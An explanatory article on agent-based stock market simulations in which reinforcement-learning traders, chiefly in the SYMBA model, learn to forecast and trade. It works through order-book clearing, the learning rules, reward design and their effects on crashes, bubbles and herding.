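# Reinforcement-learning traders in simulated stock markets: how they forecast, trade and affect price stability

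## Simulated stock markets, learning traders and unstable prices

An agent-based model of a stock market is a computer simulation in which many software traders, or agents, buy and sell a share, each by its own rules. The modeller specifies how the traders behave, and the price results from their orders rather than from a separate equation. Researchers use these models to study bubbles, crashes and bursts of volatility, which are hard to analyse mathematically when traders differ and react to one another.

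In some simulated markets, agents start without a strategy and acquire one by reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and learns to repeat those with high rewards. The best documented example is SYMBA (Système Multi-agents Boursier Artificiel), which Lussange, Lazarevich and colleagues (2019) first described in *Stock market microstructure inference via multi-agent reinforcement learning*. All its agents learn at once in the same market, so what one learns can change the prices the others learn from.

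### Orders, prices and the loop between them

Traders submit orders to an order book, which lists offers to buy (bids) and offers to sell (asks) at stated prices. Most real exchanges match orders continuously through the day, but SYMBA collects a day's orders and matches them in a single pass. It ranks the bids from highest to lowest and the asks from lowest to highest, pairs them in that order, and stops when the next bid no longer exceeds the next ask. Each pair trades at the midpoint between its bid and ask, and the last pair's midpoint becomes the next day's market price.

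Suppose three traders bid £106, £102 and £99 for one share each, and three others ask £98, £100 and £103. The first pair trades at £102 and the second at £101. The third pair cannot trade because £99 is less than £103, so the new price is £101, the midpoint of the last pair to trade. If the trader who bid £99 becomes more optimistic and bids £105 instead, the pairs that trade are £106 with £98 and £105 with £100. The trader who bid £102 no longer gets a share, and the new price is £102.50, so a change in one of the six traders' forecasts has raised the price by about 1.5 per cent.

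The next day every agent observes the new price, makes a fresh forecast, and either sends an order or waits. The order book turns the orders into another price. Once enough days have passed for an agent to compare its old forecast and trade with what happened, it adjusts its behaviour, and its new orders affect later prices. Lussange, Vrizzi and colleagues (2024), in *Mesoscale effects of trader learning behaviors in financial markets*, simulated this loop with 500 agents and one stock for 2,875 trading days, about ten years.

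Most trading programs learn by trading against a file of past prices. As Moriyama, Matsumoto and colleagues point out in *Reinforcement Learning on a Futures Market Simulator*, this assumes that no single trader's decisions affect the price. In live markets, even a small trade can move it. Ma and Huang (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance*, give the example of Amazon shares on 21 June 2012, when a purchase of just 100 shares used up offers on the selling side of the order book and the price rose at once. Training on recorded prices leaves out this effect, and a program's performance can drop sharply when it starts to trade for real.

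*Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (2025) separates two routes by which an order moves the price.

 

A trader's order can move the price directly, by consuming offers in the book, sometimes at several price levels, and indirectly, through other traders' responses. The simulator in *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* includes both effects. Replaying recorded orders, rather than recorded prices alone, captures only the direct effect. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026), for instance, recorded orders can trade against the learning agents' quotes, but no recorded participant withdraws or changes a price in response to them. In *Agentic Limit Order Books*, Rosenzweig (2026) compares trading against historical data to studying old chess games, and trading in a book full of learning agents to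 playing against a chess engine.

Recorded market data come from real traders, who cannot respond to a learning trader's orders. Simulated traders can respond, but their responses are realistic only if the modeller has designed them to behave like real traders. Rosenzweig acknowledges this limitation in a simulated order book where all traders of one type share the same settings.

### How an agent learns from rewards

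In reinforcement learning, the state is what the agent can observe of its situation, the action is what it does, and the reward is a number that scores the outcome. The policy is the table or function that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase its rewards.

Suppose an agent is in a state where the share price is well below its estimate of the share's fundamental value, meaning what the share is worth apart from its market price. The agent can buy, hold or sell, and its policy initially gives each action a probability of one third. It buys, the price rises, and it earns £2.

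Under direct policy search, the method SYMBA's agents use, the agent shifts the probabilities themselves. If *p* is the probability of an action, the rule for a success is:

- for the action that worked, new *p* = *p* + β(1 − *p*)
- for every other action, new *p* = *p* + β(0 − *p*)

Here β is the learning rate, which sets how far one outcome shifts the policy. With β = 0.1, the probability of buying rises from 0.33 to 0.40 and the other two fall to 0.30 each. A second success raises the probability of buying to 0.46. These updates make the agent more likely to buy without estimating the value of buying.

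A value-based method puts an estimate in between. In Q-learning, the best known of these methods, the agent keeps a number Q(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each state *s*, its estimate of the total future reward from taking that action there. After each step it updates the number:

new Q(*s*, *a*) = (1 − β) Q(*s*, *a*) + β [*r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*)]

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the next state, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Because of the last term, the estimate for an action reflects the position it leads to as well as its immediate payoff. If all estimates start at zero, the £2 profit raises the estimate for buying to 0.2. The agent needs a separate rule to turn estimates into actions. A common rule is to pick the action with the highest estimate nine times in ten and a random action otherwise, so that the agent keeps exploring. The probability of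 buying then jumps from one third to about 93 per cent after a single success. If the next purchase loses £3, the estimate falls to −0.12, below the zeros for holding and selling, and the agent almost stops buying.

Much of that abruptness comes from the rule the agent uses to choose actions, and a softer rule that makes actions with higher estimated value more likely would smooth it. Even with that rule, a Q-learner keeps a running estimate of each action's value, while a direct policy searcher stores only how strongly it favors each action. Actor-critic methods combine the two approaches, with one component choosing actions and another estimating their value.

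Both methods are easiest to trust when the environment stays the same, so that an action that was profitable last month will be about as profitable this month. Other learners break this condition because they change their behavior. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, explain the problem with rock-paper-scissors. Paper is the best reply to an opponent who always plays rock, but an opponent who is also learning will soon stop playing rock, so the best reply changes even though the rules do not. Researchers call this the moving target problem.

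In a share market, rewards also arrive late. SYMBA's agents judge a decision only after their investment horizon has run out, which takes between one week and six months depending on the agent. By then the other 499 agents have revised their own policies, so the reward applies to a decision made in a market that has since changed. The usual way to make a learner settle is to shrink its learning rate over time, slowly enough that it can still recover from a bad start. SYMBA instead gives each agent a constant rate, drawn between 0.05 and 0.20. That seems reasonable in a market that keeps changing, but it also means that an agent's policy may not have settled by the end of a run.

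### Types of trader and the patterns they should produce

Two types of trader recur throughout this literature. A fundamentalist expects the price to move towards fundamental value, and buys when the share looks cheap. A chartist forecasts from past prices alone, for example by assuming that a rise will continue. Fundamentalists tend to pull the price back towards fundamental value, while trend-following chartists push it further in the direction it was already going. *Agent-based Models of Financial Markets* (Samanidou, Zschischang and colleagues) reviews an early model by the economists Frankel and Froot in which the two types feed a bubble. When the price drifts away from fundamental value, some fundamentalists become chartists, which leaves fewer traders to pull it back. Milton Friedman's old objection to such models was that irrational traders lose money and disappear, but other economists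 produced counterexamples almost immediately. In SYMBA, the two types are the ends of a scale, and each agent learns its place on it within limits set at the start.

Noise traders buy and sell at random. Modellers often add them to keep trade going, because traders who all reason alike can end up with no one to trade with.

Modellers judge whether simulated prices are realistic by comparing them with stylised facts, which are statistical patterns found in most real markets. The standard list of eleven comes from Cont (2001), *Empirical properties of asset returns*. For instance, extreme price changes are far more frequent than a bell curve would allow, turbulent days cluster together, and the direction of the last price move is almost no help in predicting the next. The list is less settled than its wide use suggests. *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets* (Ratliff-Crain,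 Van Oort and colleagues, 2023) tested all eleven on the thirty shares of the Dow Jones index, using every reported trade from October 2018 to March 2019. It found clear support for eight and none for the other three, so a simulation that reproduced all eleven would match the list better than those real shares did.

### Four things that "unstable" can mean

Volatility is the size of price fluctuations, both up and down. In SYMBA it is the standard deviation of the price over a week, a month or six months, divided by the price.

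In SYMBA, a crash is a fall of more than 20 per cent from one trading day to the next. This is a severe threshold, comparable to the one-day fall of the whole American market in October 1987. A share that lost 5 per cent on each of ten successive days would be down by about 40 per cent without counting as a crash.

A bubble is a price that stays above fundamental value. Measuring a bubble requires knowing that value. The modeller knows it in a simulation, having set the company's dividends or worth, but in real markets it is disputed. A bubble can occur without the price being volatile.

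Unlike the other three, herding is something traders do. Many of them place the same kind of order because they copy one another or react alike to the same news. Herding worries people who expect software to do more of the trading. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026), for example, lists correlated behaviour among autonomous systems as a source of systemic risk.

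A model can show one kind of instability without the others. When Lussange and colleagues doubled the learning rate of a growing share of SYMBA's agents, crashes became much more frequent while volatility stayed flat. When they made agents copy the most successful trader, volatility hardly changed as long as fewer than half of the agents were copying. Low volatility also doesn't always mean that a market is working well. In some of Rosenzweig's simulations, the price barely moves because the traders have locked one another into place and the market has stopped discovering prices.

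The clearest case of a quiet bubble is in *Building an Artificial Stock Market Populated by Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (Rutkauskas and Ramanauskas, 2009). In the standard version of its market, which replaces failing traders with copies of the best ones, spells of overvaluation lasted 44 trading rounds on average, or nearly four years, since each round stands for a month. Without replacement, the average spell lasted 406 rounds, about 34 years, although the price was on average only 5.9 per cent too high.

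Learning may not be the main reason. The model removes any cash an agent holds beyond a set amount, as if the agent had spent it, so agents who tend to sell lose their buying power and those who value the share most come to dominate the market. Rutkauskas and Ramanauskas offer this as one explanation. Another is that the few remaining traders, whose rewards rise with the price, learn to push it up together. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

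### From fixed rules to learning traders

Traders in the first simulated markets did not learn. George Stigler generated random orders in the 1960s, and Kim and Markowitz, prompted by the crash of 1987, built a market with two fixed strategies. Some investors kept half their wealth in shares, and so sold after a rise, while others sold as prices fell to protect a minimum level of wealth. Samanidou and colleagues reran the model and confirmed that price swings were generally larger with more investors of the second type, at least until many of them went bankrupt. In the 1990s, agents in the Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market evolved their own forecasting rules, and agents in Brock and Hommes's model switched between ready-made rules according to past performance. Rutkauskas and Ramanauskas then introduced Q-learning, with agents that learned to forecast dividends and adjust their own valuation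 of the share. They did not fit the model to market data.

SYMBA followed in 2019. Its contribution was to give every agent two learning algorithms, one to forecast the share price and another to trade on the forecast, and to calibrate the whole market to London Stock Exchange data from 2007 to 2018. Lussange and colleagues overstated its novelty when they wrote that all earlier models had relied on "zero-intelligence" agents, which do not learn. Agents already learned in the Santa Fe market and in the Q-learning market of ten years before.

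## How an agent learns to forecast the price

On each simulated day, every SYMBA agent forecasts the share price τ days ahead, where τ is its investment horizon. It learns how to combine past prices with its own estimate, B, of the share's fundamental value. For each of 27 market situations, the agent keeps 27 probabilities, one for each way of making a forecast, and revises them as earlier forecasts reach their target dates.

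### Where the estimate of fundamental value comes from

Before trading starts, the simulation generates the share's true fundamental value for every day of the run. Lussange and colleagues modelled this series on a company's enterprise value (roughly what a buyer would pay for the whole firm) divided by its number of shares. The series is a jump process, meaning that it moves in sudden steps, about 13 a year with an average size of 5.9 per cent.

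Each agent sees only its own distorted copy, B, of the true series. B is cointegrated with the original, so the two can diverge for a while, but the gap between them does not keep growing. Lussange and colleagues report an average gap of 2.37 per cent. If the share is really worth £100, one agent might value it at £98 and another at £102, so the two have a reason to trade even if they read past prices in the same way. *Modelling crypto markets by multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Lussange, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2024) fits a later version of the model to cryptocurrency prices, with rougher agent estimates that are 4.69 per cent off on average.

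An agent's estimate of fundamental value, B, is no more accurate after ten years of trading than on the first day, and the agent can learn only how much weight to give it. The average error is small, at 2.37 per cent, and probably smaller than most real investors could hope for. This accuracy may help to explain why the most successful agents in the simulations in *Stock price formation* (Lussange, Bourgeois-Gironde and colleagues, 2019) lean towards fundamentalism.

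### What the agent observes

The agent sums up the market in three measurements and classes each as low, medium or high, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible states:

- long-run volatility, the variance of the price over the last 3τ days
- short-run volatility, the variance over the last τ days
- the gap between the price and B, as a percentage of the price, averaged over the last 3τ days

The agent compares the latest figure for each of the two volatilities with the earlier figures in its memory. A figure in the bottom quarter counts as low and one in the top quarter as high. Agents' memories vary in length from one week to almost the whole simulation, so the same day can look calm to one agent and turbulent to another. If turbulence lasts long enough, it also comes to count as normal.

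The gap instead has fixed thresholds. It is low below 10 per cent and high above 30 per cent. The agents' estimates usually miss the fundamental value by only a few per cent, so an average gap of more than 10 per cent generally means that the market price has moved away from that value.

The gap also measures only the size of the mispricing, not its direction. A share that trades at £100 has a gap of 20 per cent whether the agent values it at £80 or £120. The agent therefore can't learn to forecast differently for underpriced and overpriced shares. It can learn only whether B is a better or worse guide when the gap is large. The direction of the mispricing enters the forecast later, through B.

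### Twenty-seven ways to make a forecast

An action consists of three choices with three options each: which rule to apply to past prices, how far back to look, and how much weight to put on the result. That makes 27 actions. With 27 states, there are 729 state-action pairs.

The look-back length, here called L, can be half of τ, equal to τ, or one and a half times τ. The agent calculates the average price over the last L days (the recent average) and over the L days before those (the older average). From these and the current price P, one of three rules produces the chartist forecast, P̂:

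- mean-reverting: P̂ = P + older average − recent average
- averaging: P̂ = ½ × older average + ½ × recent average
- trend-following: P̂ = P − older average + recent average

Suppose the price is £100, the older average is £96 and the recent average is £99, a rise of £3. The mean-reverting rule forecasts £97, a reversal of that rise. The trend-following rule forecasts £103, a further rise of £3. The averaging rule forecasts £97.50.

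The look-back length L sets both how much history the agent uses and how large a price change the trend-following rule forecasts. If a price climbs steadily by 10p a day, the two averages differ by 10p times L. For an agent with a 20-day horizon, the rule adds £1, £2 or £3 to the current price when L is 10, 20 or 30 days. If the trend holds, the price will rise by £2 over those 20 days, so a trend follower that picks the 30-day look-back is forecasting that the trend will speed up.

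The agent then blends the chartist forecast with its estimate of fundamental value:

H = αP̂ + (1 − α)B

H is the final forecast, and α is the weight on past prices. An agent with α = 0 is a pure fundamentalist, and one with α = 1 is a pure chartist. The agent chooses α from three options, which depend on its reflexivity parameter ρ:

- if ρ is 0.5 or less, α can be 0, ρ or 2ρ
- if ρ is more than 0.5, α can be 2ρ − 1, ρ or 1

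Take an agent with ρ = 0.4 that values the share at £90. Its options for α are 0, 0.4 and 0.8. With the prices above, it can arrive at these forecasts:

| Rule | Chartist forecast | α = 0 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-reverting | £97.00 | £90.00 | £92.80 | £95.60 |
| Averaging | £97.50 | £90.00 | £93.00 | £96.00 |
| Trend-following | £103.00 | £90.00 | £95.20 | £100.40 |

Only one of the nine forecasts, the trend forecast with the heaviest weight on past prices, is above the current price of £100. An agent with the same data and ρ = 0.3 would have to predict a fall with this look-back, whatever it had learned, because its largest α is 0.6, which gives a trend forecast of £97.80. An agent with ρ = 0.8 must instead give past prices a weight of at least 0.6, even if they have been a poor guide for years.

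The simulation draws ρ at random between 0 and 1 for each agent. Lussange and colleagues list ρ among the variables that agents learn, but in their formulas it never changes, and the agent learns only which of its three weights to use. These weights span the widest range, from 0 to 1, when ρ = 0.5. When ρ is close to 0 or 1, the agent has little to learn. If ρ is almost 0, all 27 actions produce nearly the same forecast, B. At ρ = 0.4, the nine actions with α = 0 produce the same forecast, because the rule and the look-back length have no effect when past prices carry no weight, so the agent has 19 different forecasts to choose from.

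Lussange and colleagues acknowledge that these categories are coarse and hand-made, and give the computation required as a main reason. With five levels per measurement and per choice, the table would grow from 729 entries to 15,625. Even 729 entries are hard to explore. In *Order book regulatory impact on stock market quality* (Lussange and Gutkin, 2023), every agent starts with equal probabilities for all actions and practises for 1,000 days, after which the simulation resets its portfolio to the starting value. If an agent spread its choices evenly, it would try each of the 729 state-action pairs fewer than one and a half times during practice, and about four more times in the ten years that follow. With so few trials, the agent's policy depends heavily on how much weight each one gets.

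### Grading a forecast

The agent can't judge a forecast until τ days have passed. It then calculates the error as a percentage of the actual price:

error = |H − P| / P

where H is the old forecast and P is the price now. If the agent in the example chose the trend-following rule with α = 0.4, it forecast £95.20. If the price τ days later is £98, the error is £2.80, or 2.9 per cent.

That figure doesn't translate directly into a reward. The agent ranks the error against its own past errors, as far back as its memory reaches, and the rank sets the reward:

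| Rank of the error among the agent's own | Reward |
|---|---|
| Smallest 5 per cent | +4 |
| Next 20 per cent | +2 |
| Next 25 per cent | +1 |
| Next 25 per cent | −1 |
| Next 20 per cent | −2 |
| Largest 5 per cent | −4 |

An error of 2.9 per cent earns +4 if the agent is usually off by 8 per cent, and −4 if it is usually off by 1 per cent. The true fundamental value jumps about six times over six months but usually not at all over one week, so long-horizon agents will make larger errors however well they learn. Ranking each error against the agent's usual errors puts all agents on one scale.

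Because each forecast is judged against the agent's own recent errors, rewards don't measure skill. An agent that improves also raises the standard for its next forecast. Over a long stretch of similar conditions, rewards average about zero for good and bad forecasters alike. With a very short memory, the standard becomes almost arbitrary, since an agent that remembers one week can do well by beating a handful of recent errors.

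Another problem is that the agent keeps a single list of errors for all 27 states. Forecasting is harder in turbulent markets, so forecasts made there will tend to rank badly even when the agent picked the best action, while mediocre forecasts made in calm markets will tend to rank well. The grade therefore depends on the state as well as the action, but learning a policy only requires comparing actions within the same state.

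### How the reward changes the policy

The agent updates its action probabilities for the state in which it made the forecast, τ days earlier, not its current state. It uses the direct policy search rule already described, which moves the favoured action's probability a fraction β of the way to 1 and every other action's probability the same fraction of the way to 0. In SYMBA, the agent repeats this update as many times as the size of the reward, so a reward of +4 leads to four updates.

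At the start, each action has a probability of 1/27, or 3.7 per cent. With β = 0.1, one top-ranked forecast raises the action's probability to 13.3 per cent in the first round, then to 22.0, 29.8 and finally 36.8 per cent. Each of the other 26 actions falls from 3.7 to 2.4 per cent. In general, after *n* rounds an action that started with probability *p* has probability

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − β)ⁿ

One good forecast has made the action about 15 times as likely as any other. A second top-ranked forecast would raise its probability to 59 per cent. If the first forecast had earned a reward of +2 instead, the probability would have risen from 3.7 to 22 per cent, or to 13 per cent with a reward of +1.

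The effect varies a lot with an agent's learning rate. A single reward of +4 raises the probability of choosing an untried action to 22 per cent at the lowest learning rate in the model, 0.05, and to 61 per cent at the highest, 0.20. In the experiments that doubled β, which made crashes more frequent, the same reward would raise it to 88 per cent for the fastest learners.

Lussange and colleagues took the range for β from neuroscience research on learning rates, but repeating the update makes the effective rate higher than β. Four rounds at 0.1 have the same effect as one round at 0.34, and across the whole range of β, a top-ranked forecast has the same effect as one update at a rate between 0.19 and 0.59. An agent can therefore react to its best and worst forecasts about three times as strongly as it would with one update at the same β.

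### What happens after a bad forecast

The published rule raises the probability of an action "deemed optimal" and repeats this update according to the size of the reward, ignoring its sign. Lussange and colleagues do not explain which action becomes more likely when the reward is negative. The 2019 description, the 2024 restatement and the cryptocurrency version all have the same formula and the same omission.

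There are at least three ways to fill it. Suppose an action has reached 37 per cent after one success, β is 0.1, and the action's next forecast ranks among the agent's worst, giving a reward of −4.

If the agent applies the formula literally to the action it took, the probability rises to 59 per cent, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat its mistake. The modellers almost certainly did not intend this, since Lussange and Gutkin write that the update increases the probability of the state-action pairs with smaller forecast errors.

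The agent may instead ignore negative rewards, in which case the probability stays at 37 per cent. The effects of early luck would then be hard to undo, because the ranking would keep giving a frequently chosen action positive rewards about half the time.

The agent may instead apply the rule in reverse, cutting the action's probability by a tenth of its current value each round and dividing the lost probability among the other actions. Four rounds would lower the action's probability from 37 to 24 per cent.

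Lussange and Gutkin's sentence fits both of the last two versions. The papers don't settle which version the model uses, so the answer has to come from the C++ program, which Lussange and colleagues have published on GitHub. The difference matters because half of all forecasts receive a negative reward, and the share is probably higher for forecasts made in turbulent states. What agents do with those rewards therefore affects how fast they abandon a failing approach when market conditions change.

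### Correction with hindsight

The agents also learn about forecasts their policy did not select, which is called off-policy learning. Every τ/21 + 2 days, an agent looks back at the state it was in τ days ago, works out which of its 27 actions would have come closest to the price that has since appeared, and raises that action's probability by four rounds, as if it had earned +4.

In the example, the agent forecast £95.20 and the price turned out to be £98. The closest of the nine forecasts in the table was £96, from the averaging rule with α = 0.8. Unless a forecast using one of the other two look-back lengths would have been closer, the correction raises the probability of that action from 3.7 to 37 per cent, although the agent has never tried it.

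This correction helps with the shortage of trials, since the agent compares all 27 actions at once instead of waiting to try each of them, and it accounts for a large part of the learning. An agent with a horizon of one month makes a correction every three days, or 1.33 rounds of updating per day. The ranking of its own successes gives it an average of 0.85 rounds per day (4 rounds for 5 per cent of forecasts, 2 for 20 per cent and 1 for 25 per cent). If negative rewards have no effect, every agent with a horizon below about 57 trading days learns more from hindsight than from its successes, and that is more than two-fifths of the population. SYMBA's agents therefore learn only partly by trial and error. Much of the time they check each possible method against the answer, which is closer to supervised learning, where a program trains on examples with known answers.

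The correction has two weaknesses. First, it rewards the action that best fitted a single price, and with 27 candidates the winner will often be lucky. If the price had ended at £101 instead of £98, the trend-following rule with α = 0.8 would have been the best of the nine. Second, each correction at β = 0.1 removes about a third of the probability that the other actions held, so after five corrections in one state only 12 per cent of the earlier distribution remains. The policy then mostly reflects what would have worked on the last few occasions, which is useful while market conditions persist but misleading when they change.

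The other weakness is the assumption that the price would have been the same if the agent had forecast differently. This is nearly true for one agent among 500, but all 500 make their corrections from the same price history. After a sustained rise, many of them will shift towards trend-following at about the same time, and their new orders will affect the price they were all treating as given. Agents could therefore come to behave alike without copying one another. Running the market with the correction switched off would show how strong the effect is.

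### Other ways to learn a forecast

A Q-learning agent facing the same problem would keep 729 estimated values instead of 729 probabilities, but it would not need much of the Q-learning formula. The term for future rewards matters when an action changes the agent's later situation, as a purchase does by using up cash. A forecast has almost no effect on the next state, and its full reward is determined once the price is known, so SYMBA's forecasting rule has no discount factor or term for later rewards.

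A Q-learner's response to a bad forecast would also be clear, since a reward of +4 followed by one of −4 would nearly cancel out. In SYMBA, the response depends on how a negative reward changes the action's probability.

Policy-gradient methods are closer relatives. They also adjust the policy directly, but they work out the direction in which a small change would increase the expected reward. In the simplest version, each action has a preference score, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. After a reward *r*, the agent changes the scores as follows:

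- for the action taken, new score = score + β*r*(1 − *p*)
- for every other action, new score = score + β*r*(0 − *p*)

The terms in brackets are the same as in SYMBA's rule, but SYMBA applies them to the probabilities themselves, while the gradient method multiplies them by the reward and applies them to the scores. With β = 0.1 and 27 equally likely actions, a reward of +4 raises the chosen action's probability from 3.7 to 5.4 per cent, compared with 37 per cent in SYMBA. A larger β would close that gap. The more important difference is how the methods treat negative rewards. The reward enters the gradient formula with its minus sign, so a reward of −4 lowers the probability to 2.5 per cent, and the question left open in SYMBA's published rule doesn't arise.

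SYMBA also differs from an older line of trading programs that learn a policy directly. Lussange and colleagues list John Moody and Matthew Saffell's *Learning to trade via direct reinforcement* (2001) among the "actor-only" methods, which choose actions without estimating their value. SYMBA does this too, but Moody and Saffell's program has no forecasting step. It goes straight from market data to a trading position, and uses gradients to adjust its parameters to improve a measure of trading performance, such as return relative to risk, after transaction costs.

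They object to forecasting first because an accurate forecast isn't always a profitable one. Suppose the price is £100 and ends at £101. A forecast of £99 is off by 2 per cent and one of £104 by 3 per cent, so SYMBA's forecasting algorithm would rank the £99 forecast higher. But an agent that acted on that forecast would expect a fall and miss the gain, while one that acted on the £104 forecast would buy and make £1.

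Keeping forecasting separate from trading lets the agent grade each of its daily forecasts, whereas it can grade a trade only when an order has gone through. The separate forecast also shows how far each agent relies on past prices, which a single rule from data to position would hide. Lussange and colleagues themselves justify the structure by analogy with the Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing, in which today's price depends on expected future prices, discounted for time. The drawback is that the forecasting algorithm gets no feedback on whether its forecasts made money, because only the trading algorithm receives profits and losses.

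## How an agent learns to trade, and how orders set the price

Once an agent has a forecast, a second learning algorithm decides whether to buy, sell or wait, and at what price. This algorithm uses the same direct policy search and learning rate β as the forecasting algorithm, but it learns from profits instead of forecast errors.

### What the agent observes before it trades

The trading algorithm sorts the agent's situation into 108 states, built from five measurements:

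- the direction of the forecast: fall, stable or rise
- the variance of the price over the last 3τ days: in the bottom, middle or top third of the values the agent remembers
- cash: below 60 per cent of the starting amount, or not
- shares: worth less than 60 per cent of their starting value, or not
- the latest trading volume: zero, in the bottom third of remembered values, or higher

With nine possible actions in each state, the policy table has 972 entries.

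The agent classifies its forecast by comparing the predicted change with its earlier predictions in the same direction. A predicted rise counts as "stable" only if it is among the smallest 5 per cent of the rises the agent remembers predicting. The agent in the last section forecast £100.40 when the price was £100. That predicted rise of 0.4 per cent would usually be put in the same state as one of 20 per cent, so the agent can't learn to wait for big opportunities.

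The two portfolio measurements are also crude. An agent usually spends most of its cash when it buys and sells all its shares at once, so the measurements mostly show whether it holds shares. They can also change without a trade, because a price fall of more than 40 per cent can push the value of an agent's shares below the threshold.

### Nine orders

Each action combines a choice to sell, hold or buy with one of three pricing stances, which Lussange and Gutkin call soft, neutral and hard. A harder price makes a trade more profitable but less likely. Although the papers sometimes call selling "shorting", Lussange and colleagues describe the agents as long-only, meaning they buy shares, hold them and later sell them.

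The prices depend on the forecast H, the current price P, the previous day's spread W, and the agent's gesture *g*, a number between 0.2 and 0.8 that the simulation draws at the start:

| Stance | Bid (to buy) | Ask (to sell) |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | min(H, P) + *g*W | max(H, P) − *g*W |
| Neutral | min(H, P) | max(H, P) |
| Hard | min(H, P) − *g*W | max(H, P) + *g*W |

W is the distance between the average bid and the average ask, not the usual gap between the best bid and the best ask. If H is £100.40, P is £100, W is £2 and *g* is 0.5, then *g*W is £1. The agent can bid £101, £100 or £99, or ask £99.40, £100.40 or £101.40. The stance makes no difference if the agent holds, so the nine actions amount to seven different decisions.

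A seller offers its entire holding. A buyer divides all its cash by its ask price and rounds down to a whole number of shares. With £10,000 and a soft stance, the agent in the example would order 100 shares at up to £101 each, which is £100 more than it has, although the midpoint rule usually makes the final price lower than the bid. The other two stances leave a little cash over. Because the forecast is so close to the current price, the agent commits nearly everything it has to one order whichever stance it takes.

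Under these formulas, the size of a forecast affects the price of an order only when the agent trades against the forecast, by buying when it expects a fall or selling when it expects a rise. A buyer that forecasts £150 bids £101, £100 or £99, the same as one that forecasts £100.40, because the smaller of H and P is £100 in both cases. Similarly, an agent that forecasts a fall to £90 and decides to sell asks £99, £100 or £101. A bigger predicted rise does reduce the number of shares a buyer orders, because the buyer divides its cash by its ask price, which rises with the forecast. With £10,000 and a soft stance, an agent that forecasts £150 orders 67 shares, while one that forecasts £100.40 orders 100.

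The pricing formulas also limit how far the market price can move in a day. No bid can be higher than P + *g*W and no ask can be lower than P − *g*W, so no trade can be further from the current price, P, than the largest *g*W. Calibration tested multiplying *g* by a factor between 1 and 3, which puts the limit somewhere between 0.8 and 2.4 times the spread. A one-day fall of more than 20 per cent, SYMBA's definition of a crash, therefore needs a spread the day before of at least 8 per cent of the price, or 25 per cent if the factor is 1. If the spread is £2 and *g* = 0.5, fundamentalists who think a £100 share is worth £90 can ask no less than £99, so they can't bring the price down to £90 at once.

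Agents that trade against their forecasts, including those that must sell because their horizon has run out, keep the spread wide by placing orders further from the current price. If every agent bought when it expected a rise and sold when it expected a fall, all orders would be close to the current price, and a series of neutral orders would shrink the spread towards zero.

Lussange and colleagues found that the best-performing 10 per cent of agents tended to have small gestures and the worst-performing 10 per cent large ones. They interpret a small gesture as a willingness to bid more and ask less, and conclude that tougher negotiators don't necessarily perform better. The formulas don't support this interpretation, because a larger gesture *g* increases the soft concession as much as the hard demand. A small gesture only keeps an agent's three prices close together. The finding may instead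 mean that agents do better when they stay close to the market price.

### When an agent may buy

A filter delays purchases until a suitable day. Each day, the agent records the value of its best available action and ranks it among earlier values, which gives a percentile *p*. It may send the order only if

*p* < *k*/*w*

where *k* is the number of days since its last transaction and *w* is its trading window, a fixed number of days between one week and τ. With a window of 20 days, an agent that traded five days ago can send an order only if today's value is in the lowest quarter. After 20 days, it can always send one. If the ranks were random, an agent that chose to buy every day would wait about five days with this window and about twelve with a window of 100 days.

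The published description of this filter contradicts the rest of the method. The filter uses the "value of the best available action", which is an action-value function, the kind of estimate that a Q-learner keeps. But Lussange and colleagues say in their 2019 paper that agents update their policy without any such function, and they do not explain how an agent would calculate it. The 2024 version repeats the contradiction. The symbol might stand for the highest action probability in the agent's current state, which the agent stores. Or the program might keep a separate estimate of rewards just for the filter, which would make SYMBA's agents partly value-based.

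The direction of the inequality is odd too. The agent sorts the values in ascending order, so a low percentile means that its best action looks worse than usual. As written, the filter lets an agent trade again soon only on its least promising days. Ranking the values from highest to lowest would fix this. The papers don't show which version the C++ program uses, or what it uses as the action value. The filter spaces out an agent's purchases in any case, but whether it picks good days depends on these two details.

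The filter doesn't apply to exits, so an agent liquidates its position after τ days even if it forecasts a further rise. The papers give no separate price for these sales, and the agents send only limit orders, which trade at the stated price or better. If the usual ask formula applies, an agent with a neutral stance that forecasts £100.40 when the price is £100 would ask £100.40 and might not find a buyer.

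### How the book clears

In the pseudo-code that Lussange and colleagues published with the cryptocurrency version, every agent forecasts and chooses its trade before the order book sorts and clears the orders. All agents therefore respond to the same price, and none sees the day's other orders. Orders enter the book in a random sequence so that no agent has priority over another. The book then matches the highest bid with the lowest ask, the next-highest bid with the next-lowest ask, and so on.

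Suppose that three agents bid for one share each, and three others offer one share each:

| Bid | Ask | Result |
|---|---|---|
| £102 | £98 | Trade at £100 |
| £101 | £100 | Trade at £100.50 |
| £99 | £101 | No trade |

The volume is two shares, and the new market price is £100.50, the price of the last trade. The buyer who bid £102 pays less than the one who bid £101, because the highest bid is matched with the lowest ask. Soft bids can therefore get a low price, and they put the agent at the front of the queue. When an order is larger than the one it is matched with, the unfilled part goes to the next order in line.

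The same orders also set the spread, which determines how far the next day's soft and hard prices are from the neutral ones. Across all orders, the average bid is £100.67 and the average ask is £99.67, so the spread is £1. Lussange and Gutkin count only the orders that traded, whose averages are £101.50 and £99, so their spread is £2.50. With *g* = 0.5, an agent's next soft or hard price would differ from its neutral price by 50p with the £1 spread and by £1.25 with the £2.50 spread. The larger spread would also make the next day's maximum price move two and a half times as large.

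### Why one-sided books are dangerous

The last trade sets the price, however small it is. Suppose that the price is £100 and ten agents each try to sell 80 shares at £95. One buyer bids £100 for 95 shares and gets them at £97.50. Another bids £96 for a single share, which trades at £95.50. The official price is now £95.50, although 95 of the 96 shares sold for £97.50. The one-share trade lowered the value of every share in the market by another £2, including those held by agents that didn't trade, and the sellers still have 704 unsold shares.

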